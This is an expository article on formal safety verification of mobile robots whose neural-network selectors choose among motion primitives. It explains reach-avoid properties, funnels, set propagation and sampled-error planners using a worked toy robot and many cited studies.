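# Formal safety guarantees for neural controllers that choose among motion primitives in mobile robots

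## What does it mean to prove that a robot choosing among motion primitives is safe?

A motion primitive is a short, pre-designed movement, such as "change to the left lane", together with the low-level controller that carries it out. Many cars, drones and legged robots move by executing one primitive after another from a fixed set called the primitive library. A neural network can choose among them by using sensor readings to score every primitive, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. Formally verifying such a robot means proving mathematically that it will not hit anything and will arrive within a time limit, even though wind, slipping wheels and inexact sensors push it off its planned path. The subject combines robotics, control theory and formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with proofs about programs and machines.

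### Two levels of control

The upper level of the design is the selector, a network that scores the primitives. At the lower level, each primitive has a tracking controller, a feedback rule that corrects the difference between the robot's actual and planned positions. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer, 2021) gives an example in which a simulated car on a five-lane highway has three primitives: change to the left lane, keep the lane, or change to the right lane. The selector, a network with 1,043 parameters, receives the relative positions of the five nearest vehicles and returns three scores. A controller then steers the car along a smooth curve into the chosen lane, and at the end of the curve the selector scores the primitives again using new positions. Each choice therefore changes what the robot senses next, so the robot, sensors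 and selector form a closed loop. Safety is a property of the whole loop, because a network can give sensible scores for every single reading and still lead the robot into a dead end over several choices.

Recent legged robots have the same structure. *MUJICA* (2026), a control system for robots with wheels on their legs, trains several locomotion skills and freezes them, then trains a selector that uses recent body-sensor readings to assign a probability to each skill. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a high-level policy sequences walking, climbing onto a box and climbing down from it. It also sends steering commands to the skill it has picked, so only part of its decision is a choice from a finite set.

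Roboticists use motion primitives for several reasons. Planners that optimise a whole trajectory while the robot moves need heavy computation and can become numerically unstable. *STITCHER* (2025), a planner built on primitives, presents selection from a precomputed library as the remedy. Primitives can also be reused. *Efficient Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Precomputed Translation-Invariant Edge Bundles* (2026) simulates short movements from the origin once, offline, and then applies them anywhere in the workspace, which works for robots whose dynamics do not depend on their position. According to *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025), learning to track primitives takes much less time and computation than learning the robot's dynamics, and a path made by joining trackable primitives is also feasible.

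Choosing among motion primitives sacrifices some quality in the motion. *STITCHER* acknowledges that such planners can be short-sighted and do poorly over long distances in complicated surroundings. *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026) argues that switching abruptly between separate skills may overlook the states between them.

Separating the choice of primitives from their execution helps verification because the proof can be split the same way. *A Modular Framework for Motion Planning using Safe-by-Design Motion Primitives* (2019) divides space into boxes, verifies the primitives inside a box, and checks separately that the high-level policy leads every run from box to box until it reaches the goal. The policy in its example is a handmade plan that a reader can inspect, whereas a neural selector provides no such plan. A survey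 by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), lists hierarchical policies among the areas that formal methods have explored far less than single-agent ones.

The division works only if the upper level's proof relies on what a primitive does, not on its name. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes this problem in a published highway-driving case study. In the simulator's configuration, "brake" lowered the target speed, and a low-level controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up.

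### A robot small enough to check by hand

Consider a round robot of radius 0.1 m on a flat floor. Let x be the distance its centre has moved forward and y its distance to the left of a reference line, both in metres. The robot starts at x = 0, with y anywhere between 0.2 and 0.45. Its library holds three primitives, each lasting one second:

- F (forward) moves the robot by (1, 0).
- L (left) moves it by (1, +0.5).
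- R (right) moves it by (1, −0.5).

After t seconds of a primitive, the robot may be up to 0.1t m from its planned position on each axis, reaching 0.1 m at the end. The next primitive starts from wherever the robot has ended up, so errors from successive primitives add up. An obstacle fills the rectangle with x from 1.5 to 2.5 and y from −0.2 to 0.2. After three primitives, the robot's centre should lie in the goal, the rectangle with x from 2.6 to 3.4 and y from 0.4 to 1.4.

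The selector reads one number, the lateral position m, which equals y when the sensor is exact. It computes three scores:

- L = ReLU(m)
- R = ReLU(−m)
- F = 2 ReLU(m − 0.3) + 2 ReLU(−m − 0.3)

The selector chooses the primitive with the highest score, and chooses F in a tie. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks with millions of parameters also use ReLU, so this selector is a real neural network, though a very small one with four hidden units.

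| Reading m | Score L | Score R | Score F | Primitive executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | F |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | R |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F (tie) |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | L |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.3 | L |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | F (tie) |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | F |

For positive readings, the score of L rises from zero with slope 1. The score of F stays at zero until m = 0.3 and then rises with slope 2, so the two scores are equal when 2(m − 0.3) = m, at m = 0.6. The selector therefore picks L for every reading between 0 and 0.6 and F from 0.6 up. For negative readings, R takes the place of L. The robot thus moves away from the line y = 0, where the obstacle lies, and goes straight once it is far enough out. At a reading of exactly 0, however, all three scores are zero and the tie rule sends the robot straight ahead, towards the obstacle.

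Suppose the robot starts at y = 0.3 and no errors occur. The reading is 0.3, so the controller chooses L, which brings the robot to (1, 0.8). The reading is now 0.8, so the controller chooses F, and the robot moves to (2, 0.8) and then to (3, 0.8), which is inside the goal. This is only one of infinitely many runs, and it doesn't show what happens when the robot starts at y = 0.2 and every error pushes it to the right.

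### What a finite menu changes

A network that outputs a steering angle can return any value in a range, and a proof has to cover the robot's motion under all of them. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) distinguish continuous commands from a finite set of actions by what a verification tool has to determine. For continuous commands, the tool computes the smallest and largest output over a region of states. For a finite set of actions, it checks whether the network could choose each action somewhere in the region.

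In the finite case, the result is a short list of possible primitives. For the small robot and readings between 0.5 and 0.7, the list is L and F, and R is impossible. Engineers can analyse each primitive once, in advance, by computing its funnel, a set that encloses every state the robot can pass through while the primitive runs. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) uses finiteness in another way. Its test case is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that picks one of five turn rates every second. The analysis stores sets of states as boxes and attaches exactly one turn rate to each box, which records which command belongs to which states. This is possible only because there are finitely many commands.

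Choosing among primitives also complicates a proof in two ways. First, the selector's output changes abruptly at a threshold. At a reading of 0.59 the small robot executes L, at 0.60 it executes F, and one second later the two planned positions are half a metre apart. A network that steers continuously would normally give almost the same command for both readings. If the robot could be on either side of such a threshold, the proof has to follow both movements. Second, the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of choices. Three primitives over three choices allow 27 sequences, which are easy to list, but the simulated drone of Gurgen and colleagues has seven primitives and makes up to 14 choices, which allows about 678 billion. Most of those sequences cannot occur, because the selector can pick only a few primitives from any one region, but the proof has to establish which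 primitives those are.

When two or more primitives have the same score, a rule must decide between them, and the proof has to use the same rule as the robot. Prebet and colleagues, whose network scores braking, idling and accelerating, include their rule in the formal model. It selects braking in any tie that includes braking, and idling in a tie between idling and accelerating.

### The reach-avoid property

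So far, "safe" has meant that the robot avoids collisions and arrives in time. This is a reach-avoid property, which requires the robot to enter a goal region within a time limit without entering an unsafe region before then. Avoidance alone would be too weak a requirement, because a robot that never moves avoids every fixed obstacle.

To state it exactly, let S be the set of allowed starts, W the set of allowed disturbances and V the set of allowed sensing errors. A disturbance is any bounded effect, such as wind, slip or model error, that pushes the robot off its planned movement. Let U be the set of unsafe states, G the goal and K the largest permitted number of primitives. With a start s, a disturbance w and a series of sensing errors v all fixed, the closed loop can unfold in only one way. Write q(t) for the robot's state at time t in that run, and t_k for the moment when the k-th primitive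 ends, with t_0 = 0. The robot has the reach-avoid property if:

> for every s in S, every w in W and every v in V, there is a k ≤ K such that q(t_k) is in G, and q(t) is outside U at every time t from 0 to t_k.

For the small robot, S is the strip of starting positions with y from 0.2 to 0.45, and K is 3. W contains every error pattern within the 0.1 m limits, and V contains only zero as long as the sensor is exact. U contains every position at which the robot's centre is inside the obstacle or less than 0.1 m from it.

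Because "there is a k" comes last in the definition, a gust may delay one run by a primitive without breaking the property. If it came first, all runs would have to arrive at the same step. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses an intermediate version, in which the arrival step may depend on the start, but all the states that disturbances can produce from that start must lie in the goal at the same step. It also requires the robot to avoid unsafe states over the whole time horizon, including after arrival. *Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) requires only that the system stay in the safe set until it reaches the target. A car that drives through its destination and then hits a wall would satisfy this definition but not the one in *Closing the Loop*. For the small robot the definitions agree, provided that arrival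 counts only at the end of a primitive, as in the definition above. After two primitives x is at most 2.2, short of the goal, so the robot can arrive only at the end of the third, which is also the end of the time horizon.

Another difference is whether the controls have already been chosen. *Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification* concerns whether, from each start, some admissible sequence of controls leads safely to the target. A trained selector's choices are already fixed, so the question is whether those choices lead there safely. A library can contain a safe sequence from every start while the selector fails to choose it. For example, a version of the small robot that always chose F would run into the obstacle from y = 0.25, although L was available.

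The phrase "every time t" also includes the moments while a primitive is running. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of the same aircraft system because it examined only separate instants. If we checked the small robot only at the ends of its primitives, we would find it near x = 1, 2 and 3 and miss a thin pole at x = 1.5.

### Soundness and over-approximation

Verification tools work with sets of states because no computer can try infinitely many starts and disturbances one at a time. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the robot can be in at that time, over all allowed starts and disturbances. The property holds if these sets never touch U and the final one lies inside G.

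The reachable set usually cannot be computed exactly. Clavière and colleagues point out that the safety problem is undecidable for a system with nonlinear dynamics, meaning that no algorithm can settle every instance. They add that checking properties of a ReLU network on its own is already NP-hard, so the known exact methods can take exponentially long. The alternative is to compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger. If the larger set misses the unsafe region, so does the true one, and if the larger set fits inside the goal, the true one does too, so an over-approximation can be used to prove both parts of the reach-avoid property.

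A method built this way is sound, meaning it never declares an unsafe system safe, but it may fail to prove that a safe system is safe. When the enlarged set overlaps U, either a collision is really possible or the overlap consists of states the robot can never reach, and the calculation cannot distinguish these cases. Katz and colleagues therefore label some regions of states guaranteed safe and the rest inconclusive. A sound method is also complete if every failure it reports can really happen.

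For example, the small robot's centre must stay at least 0.1 m from the obstacle, so the forbidden region is the obstacle grown by 0.1 m on all sides, a rectangle with rounded corners. A plain rectangle with x from 1.4 to 2.6 and y from −0.3 to 0.3 contains this whole region and is easier to compute with. Any path of the centre that avoids the plain rectangle is free of collisions. But the point (1.41, 0.29) lies inside the plain rectangle even though it is about 0.127 m from the obstacle's corner, which is far enough for the robot to pass. The simplified test would therefore reject a path through that point even if the path were harmless.

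An over-approximation must be tight enough to be useful, since a set containing all of space is sound but proves nothing. Akinwande and colleagues note that sound bounds on a network's output can be too loose to establish a property, and that the standard fix is to split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. Splitting takes time, and they name scalability as the central obstacle to closed-loop proofs because current tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous machines.

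Researchers who verify neural networks treat an unsound answer as far worse than no answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how an annual contest scores verification tools. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect verdict loses 150. They also explain that an algorithm that is sound in theory may not be sound for the deployed network. Many verification algorithms treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network calculates with rounded ones, so the verdict on a case extremely close to a decision boundary can depend on details of the software. For a network that selects motion primitives, those boundaries are the sensor readings at which two primitives tie.

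### Four kinds of claim

Published results on robot safety often look alike and promise different things. They differ in what the word "every" covers.

A worst-case proof covers every start, disturbance and sensing error within stated bounds. It doesn't use probabilities, so a disturbance that occurs once in a million years counts as much as an everyday one. Such a proof can cover unlimited time. Prebet and colleagues proved that a car following certain rules for braking and accelerating never hits the car ahead or behind on a single lane, however long the trip. The weakness of a worst-case proof is that it applies only within its bounds. If the small robot's floor were slippery enough to cause an error of 0.2 m, a proof that assumes errors of at most 0.1 m would not apply.

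If errors follow a bell curve, they have no firm bound, and no worst-case proof can succeed because some possible error, however improbable, would carry the robot into the obstacle. The natural alternative is to prove that the robot is safe with a certain probability over the noise. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) defines its reach-avoid set as the starting states from which the system can reach the goal before the unsafe region, within a fixed time, with probability greater than a chosen threshold. The surroundings stay the same, and the probability is only as accurate as the assumed distribution of the noise.

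The uncertainty can lie in the surroundings instead. A delivery robot meets a different arrangement of furniture in every building, and nobody can list them all in advance. A probabilistic guarantee over environments treats them as random draws from one unknown distribution, from which the engineers have a sample. Gurgen and colleagues combine this kind of guarantee with a worst-case one. For their highway car, they derive a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average share of ten planned movements that the car fails to complete before a collision in new environments. The bound holds with a chosen probability over the training sample. With 4,000 training environments and a probability of 0.99, the limit was 16.23 per cent, and they state that it applies to any disturbance within the disturbance bounds. In simulated driving with disturbances, the average was 14.44 per cent. The bound is therefore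 fairly tight, but it covers only the average over traffic situations and does not guarantee safety in any particular one.

Tests cover only the runs performed. If 1,000 independent runs produce no crash, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the crash probability per run is below about 0.3 per cent, provided that future runs come from the same distribution as the tests. Clavière and colleagues cite a much stricter requirement from aviation, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Falsification, a directed search for a run that goes wrong, uses the testing effort more efficiently. Finding a crash proves that the robot can crash, but as Manganaris and colleagues stress, finding none does not guarantee that it is safe.

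A neural controller can complete 1,000 test runs without a crash and still fail verification, as Prebet and colleagues found in a highway study. They trained their first network among cars that rarely brake hard, and it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car in front made an emergency stop. They trained a second network with frequent emergency stops, and it did not crash in any of 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead. The verification tool then searched all the states from which a safe response exists and, in 1.9 hours, found 11,059 regions where the second network's choice broke the safety conditions. Breaking a condition does not always lead to a crash, so they ran a simulation from a representative point of each region, and 8,713 of these ended in a collision when the front car braked. In 40 of those cases even immediate braking led to a crash, which they traced to the simulator's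 coarse time steps. With finer steps those crashes under braking disappeared, while nearly all of the ones caused by the network remained.

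## How is one motion primitive bounded when actuation is imperfect?

No tracking controller follows its planned path exactly, so a safety proof needs a bound on how far the robot can stray while a primitive runs. A funnel provides this bound by assigning a set F(t) to each time t of the movement. If the robot's state starts in the inlet F(0), it must be in F(t) at every time t, under any disturbance within the given bounds. Funnels usually take too long to recompute while the robot is moving.

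### The funnel of L

The funnel of the small robot's primitive L is simple enough to work out by hand. Its planned movement after t seconds is (t, 0.5t) and its error is at most 0.1t on each axis, so from the allowed starts the robot's centre lies in this box:

> x from 0.9t to 1.1t, and y from 0.2 + 0.4t to 0.45 + 0.6t.

The box is the inlet at t = 0 and the outlet at t = 1, where x ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and y from 0.6 to 1.05. Together, the boxes for all times between 0 and 1 fill the swept set of L, a pentagon with corners at (0, 0.2), (1.1, 0.6), (1.1, 1.05), (0.9, 1.05) and (0, 0.45). This set extends only to x = 1.1, and the forbidden region around the obstacle begins at x = 1.4, so L cannot cause a collision from any allowed start.

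The outlet is larger than the inlet. It is 0.2 m long in the x direction instead of 0 m, and 0.45 m wide instead of 0.25 m. Each further primitive adds 0.1 m of possible error on each axis, which makes 0.2 m after two primitives and 0.3 m after three. The error can grow without limit because nothing in the example steers the robot back to its intended line.

### A boundary the robot cannot cross

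*Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2017) computes funnels for robots that correct their errors. A function V(t, e) measures the size of e, the robot's deviation from its planned state at time t. The funnel at time t is the set of all deviations for which V(t, e) ≤ ρ(t), where ρ(t) is a limit that may change over time.

V resembles a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory that works like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl. If the height always falls, the ball must settle at the bottom. A funnel needs less than this, since V may rise as long as it rises more slowly than the limit does at the boundary:

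> whenever V(t, e) = ρ(t), dV/dt < dρ/dt, for every time t during the primitive and every allowed disturbance w.

A robot could leave the funnel only by crossing its boundary, but there the limit rises faster than V, so the robot ends up inside again. Because F(0) must contain all allowed starts, this proves that no run leaves the funnel.

One axis of the small robot shows how the condition works. Suppose that the disturbance w pushes the robot sideways at up to 0.1 m/s, and that a controller steers it back at k metres per second for each metre of deviation, so that de/dt = −ke + w. Let V = e² and ρ = r², where r is half the width of the funnel. At the boundary the worst disturbance pushes straight outwards, and the condition becomes

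> dr/dt > 0.1 − kr.

Without correction, k is zero and the half-width must grow by slightly more than 0.1 m per second, which matches the growth found by hand. With k = 1 and the same disturbance, the right-hand side is negative whenever r exceeds 0.1. The error therefore no longer accumulates, and a funnel with a constant half-width of 0.11 m is valid for a movement of any length.

### Checking the condition by computer

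The deviation of a real aircraft has a dozen components, and the condition has to hold at infinitely many points of the boundary. Majumdar and Tedrake turn it into a question about polynomials that a computer can answer:

1. An optimiser finds a path, and the commands that produce it, which satisfy the robot's equations of motion.
2. Polynomials replace the equations of motion near that path. V, ρ and the feedback rule are polynomials as well.
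3. The condition now requires the polynomial dρ/dt − dV/dt to be positive on the boundary. Deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative everywhere is NP-hard, but there is an easier test that suffices, which is to write it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1 and so can never be negative. Searching for such squares is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices for which efficient algorithms exist.
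4. The polynomial needs to be positive only on the boundary, during the primitive and for allowed disturbances. The software therefore looks for extra polynomials L, M and N, of which M and N must themselves be sums of squares, such that

> dρ/dt − dV/dt − L·(V − ρ) − M·t(T − t) − N·g(w)

is a sum of squares. T is the duration of the primitive, and g(w) is a polynomial that is non-negative exactly when the disturbance w is allowed. On the boundary V − ρ is zero, and the last two terms only subtract non-negative amounts. If the whole expression is still non-negative, dρ/dt − dV/dt must be too.

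5. Many funnels pass this test, and the software looks for a small one. Searching for V and L at the same time is hard because the expression multiplies them together. The software therefore holds V and ρ fixed while it improves the extra polynomials, then holds L fixed while it improves V and ρ, and repeats. The funnel's volume never increases from one round to the next, but the search can stop at a funnel that is not the smallest possible.

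The same search can also design a controller to keep the funnel narrow if each round includes a further step that adjusts the feedback rule.

Majumdar and Tedrake's method is sound, but the funnels computed in their experiments are only close approximations to sound ones. They used third-degree Taylor approximations of the equations of motion, which omit higher-order terms, and checked the condition at only 10 or 15 moments during each movement. They acknowledge that checking at sampled moments gives no exact certificate, although earlier numerical examples suggested that the loss of accuracy can be quite small.

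Actuator limits need separate treatment because a controller cannot correct an error if the motor is already at full power. One option is to check the boundary condition for every combination of inputs at their upper limit, at their lower limit or in between, which gives 3^m cases for m inputs. Another is to require the controller's commands to stay within the limits everywhere in the funnel. This takes less computation, since the number of conditions grows only in proportion to m, but the funnel is more conservative.

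### A car, a quadrotor and an airplane

Majumdar and Tedrake built libraries for three vehicles. The first two were simulations and the third was a real model airplane.

| | Ground vehicle | Quadrotor | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Primitives | 20 | 21 | 40 |
| Uncertainty included | Speed anywhere from 9 to 11 m/s | Sideways acceleration of up to 0.1 m/s² from wind | None |
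| Computing time per funnel | 5–10 minutes | 20–25 minutes | About 1 hour for the first |

Majumdar and Tedrake tested the ground vehicle in 100 environments with randomly placed obstacles. Its planner looked for funnels free of obstacles and could check the whole library about 50 times a second. A second planner used the same 20 paths without funnels and picked the one with the greatest clearance. Each planner drove until the vehicle hit something, and the vehicle went clearly farther with the funnel planner. In one scene the vehicle could go straight through a narrow gap or swerve around both obstacles. The swerve's planned path had more clearance, but its funnel was so much wider that the vehicle could hit an obstacle, while the straight path was safe.

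A narrow funnel does not help if no funnel in the library fits between the obstacles. For the quadrotor, Majumdar and Tedrake derived conditions on the surroundings that guarantee some funnel always fits. Each obstacle must be narrow enough for the library's most sideways movements to get around it, and neighbouring obstacles must be far enough apart for some funnel, widened by the size of the quadrotor, to pass between them. In a forest that meets these conditions, the quadrotor can fly indefinitely without a collision.

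Majumdar and Tedrake tested funnels on an airplane that weighed 76.6 g, had a wingspan of 0.44 m and left its launcher at 4 to 5 m/s. They flew one manoeuvre 30 times from different starting states in its funnel's inlet, and all 30 flights stayed inside the funnel in all 12 state variables. They then set up 15 obstacle courses from poles and a hoop, where about a third of the gaps were narrower than the wingspan. The planner received the obstacle positions only after launch. The airplane completed 14 courses and clipped a pole on the other. Majumdar and Tedrake traced the failure to an aggressive manoeuvre that pushed the controls to their limits. The funnel computation had ignored those limits to save time.

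### Moving a set forward in time

Set propagation bounds a motion primitive by starting from the set of allowed initial states, computing a set that contains every state the robot can reach a fraction of a second later, and repeating this until the primitive ends. It doesn't require searching for a function V. The main difficulty is storing the sets in a form that is easy to transform.

A common choice is the zonotope, a centre point plus a number of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor that can take any value from −1 to 1. The inlet of L is the zonotope with centre (0, 0.325) and one vector, (0, 0.125). The planned movement shifts the centre to (1, 0.825), and the disturbance adds two vectors, one for each axis. The outlet is therefore

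> (1, 0.825) + a·(0, 0.125) + b·(0.1, 0) + c·(0, 0.1), with a, b and c between −1 and 1,

which is exactly the box found earlier.

For linear dynamics, these operations are simple and precise. Nonlinear dynamics bend the set, but a zonotope has only flat sides. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2020) uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides because their factors may also appear as squares and products. At each step, the algorithm replaces the dynamics with a Taylor polynomial and adds a set large enough to contain the approximation error. Taylor models, which polynomial zonotopes generalise, similarly store the reachable states as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error.

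Set propagation includes the remainder, so it produces a true over-approximation, unlike the time-sampled funnels of Majumdar and Tedrake. But the set it computes is larger than necessary, partly because the remainder of each step becomes part of the set that the next step starts from. The number of vectors describing the set also keeps growing, so the algorithm has to merge some of them into a simpler, larger set to keep the calculation manageable.

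Both approaches assume known equations of motion and bounded disturbances. The sums-of-squares method also needs polynomials, and it over-estimates because its level sets have restricted shapes (often ellipsoids) and its search may stop early. It can design the controller and the funnel together, whereas set propagation analyses an existing controller. The computation needed for Kochdumper and colleagues' propagation algorithm grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables, so doubling that number multiplies the computation by about 32. Majumdar and Tedrake argue that their method may over-estimate less for strongly nonlinear robots than propagation based on linearised dynamics. That argument does not directly apply to Kochdumper and colleagues' algorithm, which uses polynomial zonotopes because they enclose nonlinear motion more tightly.

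### A smaller set for the measured state

A precomputed funnel has to cover every starting state in its inlet, but a sensor may locate the robot much more precisely when a primitive begins. The small robot's outlet is 0.45 m wide mainly because y can start anywhere between 0.2 and 0.45. Once the sensor has measured y, most of that width is unnecessary.

Kochdumper and colleagues found a way to remove it without repeating the analysis. In the zonotope for L, the factor a describes the starting position, y = 0.325 + 0.125a, and it still appears in the formula for the outlet. If the robot measures y = 0.3, then a = −0.2. Substituting this into the formula gives an outlet with y from 0.7 to 0.9, reducing its width from 0.45 m to 0.2 m. The factors b and c remain free because measuring the start gives no information about later disturbances.

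The method works only if every step of the propagation preserves the link between a starting state and the states it leads to. Storing a set as a list of corner points can break this link. In an example from Kochdumper and colleagues, the point 2 lies three quarters of the way along the interval [−1, 3]. The function 2x² maps that interval to [0, 18]. Three quarters of the way along the new interval is 13.5, but the function's value at 2 is 8. Kochdumper and colleagues proved that their algorithm with polynomial zonotopes preserves the link, so the extracted set contains every state the robot can reach from the measured start.

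Extraction takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of state variables. For a car turning left at about 20 m/s, extraction took 0.06 seconds, while a new reachability analysis took 21.4 seconds. A robot can therefore use a much smaller set to check its next primitive against obstacles, and may find that a movement it would have rejected is safe.

### Reusing and joining funnels

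The symmetry that lets a robot reuse a precomputed movement anywhere in its workspace also applies to funnels. Shifting a quadrotor's funnel to a new position or turning it to a new compass direction, along with the path that the controller tracks, gives another valid funnel. This fails if the disturbance bounds depend on position, for example if part of the floor is wet.

Speed and tilt affect how the robot moves, so a funnel for level flight at 2 m/s does not bound the motion of a quadrotor that starts at 5 m/s. A robot may therefore execute one primitive after another only if the outlet of the first funnel lies inside the inlet of the second. If any possible end state lies outside that inlet, the second funnel does not bound the run that continues from there. In a few launches during the airplane experiments, for example, the airplane touched the operator's hand. This left it outside the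 inlets of most or all of its funnels, and the planner switched off the propeller and let it glide to a halt.

Majumdar and Tedrake distinguish three versions of this requirement. Two funnels are sequentially composable if the outlet of the first fits inside the inlet of the second without any shift. They are composable "modulo invariances" if the outlet fits after some shift of the second funnel. They are runtime composable if, for each possible end state of the first funnel, some shift of the second puts that state inside its inlet. The last version is the easiest to satisfy because the robot chooses the shift after measuring its end state. Only the quantities that cannot be shifted, such as speed and tilt, must already fall within the second inlet's range.

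In the running example, L is not composable with itself in either of the first two senses. Its outlet is 0.2 m by 0.45 m, and no shift fits that into an inlet of zero length and 0.25 m width. Enlarging the inlet to 0.2 m by 0.45 m doesn't help, because the outlet then grows to 0.4 m by 0.65 m. With the correcting controller and a funnel of constant half-width 0.11 m on each axis, the inlet and outlet are the same size, so the robot can repeat the primitive any number of times as long as the controller keeps tracking the original line.

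L is runtime composable with itself, however, because the small robot's state is just its position, all of which can be shifted. In operation, the robot starts each primitive wherever the last one ended, and the funnel applies afresh from there. But when a proof is prepared in advance, the end state is unknown, so the proof has to cover the next funnel shifted to every point of the outlet. The region covered by these shifted funnels grows 0.2 m longer and wider with each primitive.

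Roboticists record which primitives may follow which in a maneuver automaton, a graph introduced by Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron. Their version consists of steady motions, such as flying straight at constant speed, and maneuvers that lead from one steady motion to another. One primitive can follow another if its planned starting state, such as speed and tilt, equals the planned final state of the first. Majumdar and Tedrake point out that for funnels this test is neither necessary nor sufficient. Disturbances can carry the robot outside the second funnel's inlet even when the planned paths match, and the first funnel's outlet can fit inside that inlet even when they don't. Their graph therefore has an arrow from one funnel to another only if the two are runtime composable. For tasks without an end, such as flying through a forest indefinitely, they recommend making every funnel reachable from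 every other along the arrows, since otherwise some choices permanently rule out others. In their ground vehicle and quadrotor libraries, any funnel can follow any other directly.

*A Framework for Multi-Vehicle Navigation using Feedback-Based Motion Primitives* (Vukosavljev, Kroeze and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example with three primitives, Hold, Forward and Backward, for a vehicle on a line divided into segments. A vehicle that leaves a segment under Forward may continue with Forward or Hold, but it has to stop before it can use Backward. On a plane, combining the three choices for each axis gives nine primitives. If the vehicle moves forward on both axes, it may leave its box through either side or through the corner, and the automaton has a separate set of transitions for each case.

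These primitives have no fixed duration. *A Modular Framework for Motion Planning using Safe-by-Design Motion Primitives* explains that each one is a feedback rule that applies throughout a region, and the next begins when the vehicle enters a new box. If a gust delays the vehicle, it switches primitives later, whereas a funnel indexed by time has to be wide enough to include the delay. The drawback is that every movement has to run from one box of the grid to another.

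### Robots that are hard to model

All the methods so far need equations of motion that are both accurate and simple enough to analyse. Such equations are hard to obtain for a car sliding sideways into a parking space. *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (Chung, Jung et al., 2024) presents PARC, a method that handles robots like this by bounding the planned movement and the robot's deviation from it separately.

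The plan comes from a deliberately simple model, which for a small wheeled robot might have a constant speed and turning rate. PARC divides the model's states into regions and approximates the motion in each region with an affine rule, which takes the state x to Cx + d one time step later. If the goal is the set of states satisfying Ax ≤ b, the states that reach it in one step are exactly those with A(Cx + d) ≤ b, which is another set with flat sides. PARC repeats this calculation backwards from the goal along one known sequence of regions, so it keeps only one set at each step. A general tool that followed every possible sequence produced 8,836 sets after five steps and took 29 seconds. Because the state x includes the speed and turning rate, the result covers a family of movements, and fixing those two values gives one motion primitive.

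Chung and colleagues bound the deviation by simulating a detailed model of the robot from many starting states and recording the largest distance between the planned and simulated motion in each time interval. They enlarge the obstacles by these distances and shrink the goal by the largest error at the end of the motion. If the plan avoids the enlarged obstacles and ends in the smaller goal, the robot avoids the true obstacles and ends in the true goal, provided its errors never exceed the recorded ones.

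Recording errors separately for each moment matters in tight spaces. In one simulated test, a quadrotor 0.54 m wide had to fly through a 0.85 m gap, leaving 0.31 m to spare. Its controller could be 0.5 m off at first but became more accurate over time. KDF, a planner that used the largest error for the whole flight, found no plan from any of the 3,700 starting positions. PARC found plans from 341 of them because it could let the quadrotor wait until the error had shrunk before entering the gap. With a 3 m gap, both planners succeeded from all 2,400 starting positions, and KDF was several times faster.

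Another comparison shows that worst-case assumptions can make a planner too conservative to reach its goal. FaSTrack, which models the plan and the controller as opponents, had to allow for an error region 2.47 m wide, so it could not get a quadrotor through a 1.8 m gap from any of 8,100 starts. PARC succeeded from 2,592 of them, and neither method caused a collision. A neural network trained to balance safety against reaching the goal succeeded from 576 starts and violated safety from all the others.

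For the sliding car, Chung and colleagues fitted the simple model to data from simulated drifting. PARC took 5.5 seconds to compute a set of starts and plans that park the car between two others. None of the plans sampled from this set led to a collision in simulation. The set was small, so the manoeuvre works only from a narrow range of starts. Chung and colleagues also tested PARC on a slow wheeled robot, which succeeded from all 17 starting positions in passing through a gap less than twice its width.

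NeuralPARC, which Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024) present in *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability*, needs only recordings of the robot's movements, not equations of motion. A ReLU network, separate from the selector that chooses primitives, learns to predict the robot's path from the settings of the movement, such as the initial heading. Because a ReLU network is a collection of affine rules, each valid in its own region, an algorithm can apply the same backward calculation as PARC region by region. The method assumes that moving the starting point shifts the whole path by the same amount. Chung and colleagues tested it on a drifting model car and on a small boat in strong disturbances, whose controller was another neural network.

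PARC and NeuralPARC share the weakness that they estimate the largest error from samples, which may be smaller than the true maximum. Chung and colleagues state as an assumption that enough samples will find the worst case, and they say that true safety guarantees require further mathematical work on this point. In the wheeled-robot test, they added 5 mm to the simulated errors to allow for differences between simulation and reality. The calculation that follows the sampling is rigorous, but a single gust stronger than any in the recordings could still push the robot outside its bound.

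## How can every primitive the network might choose be found?

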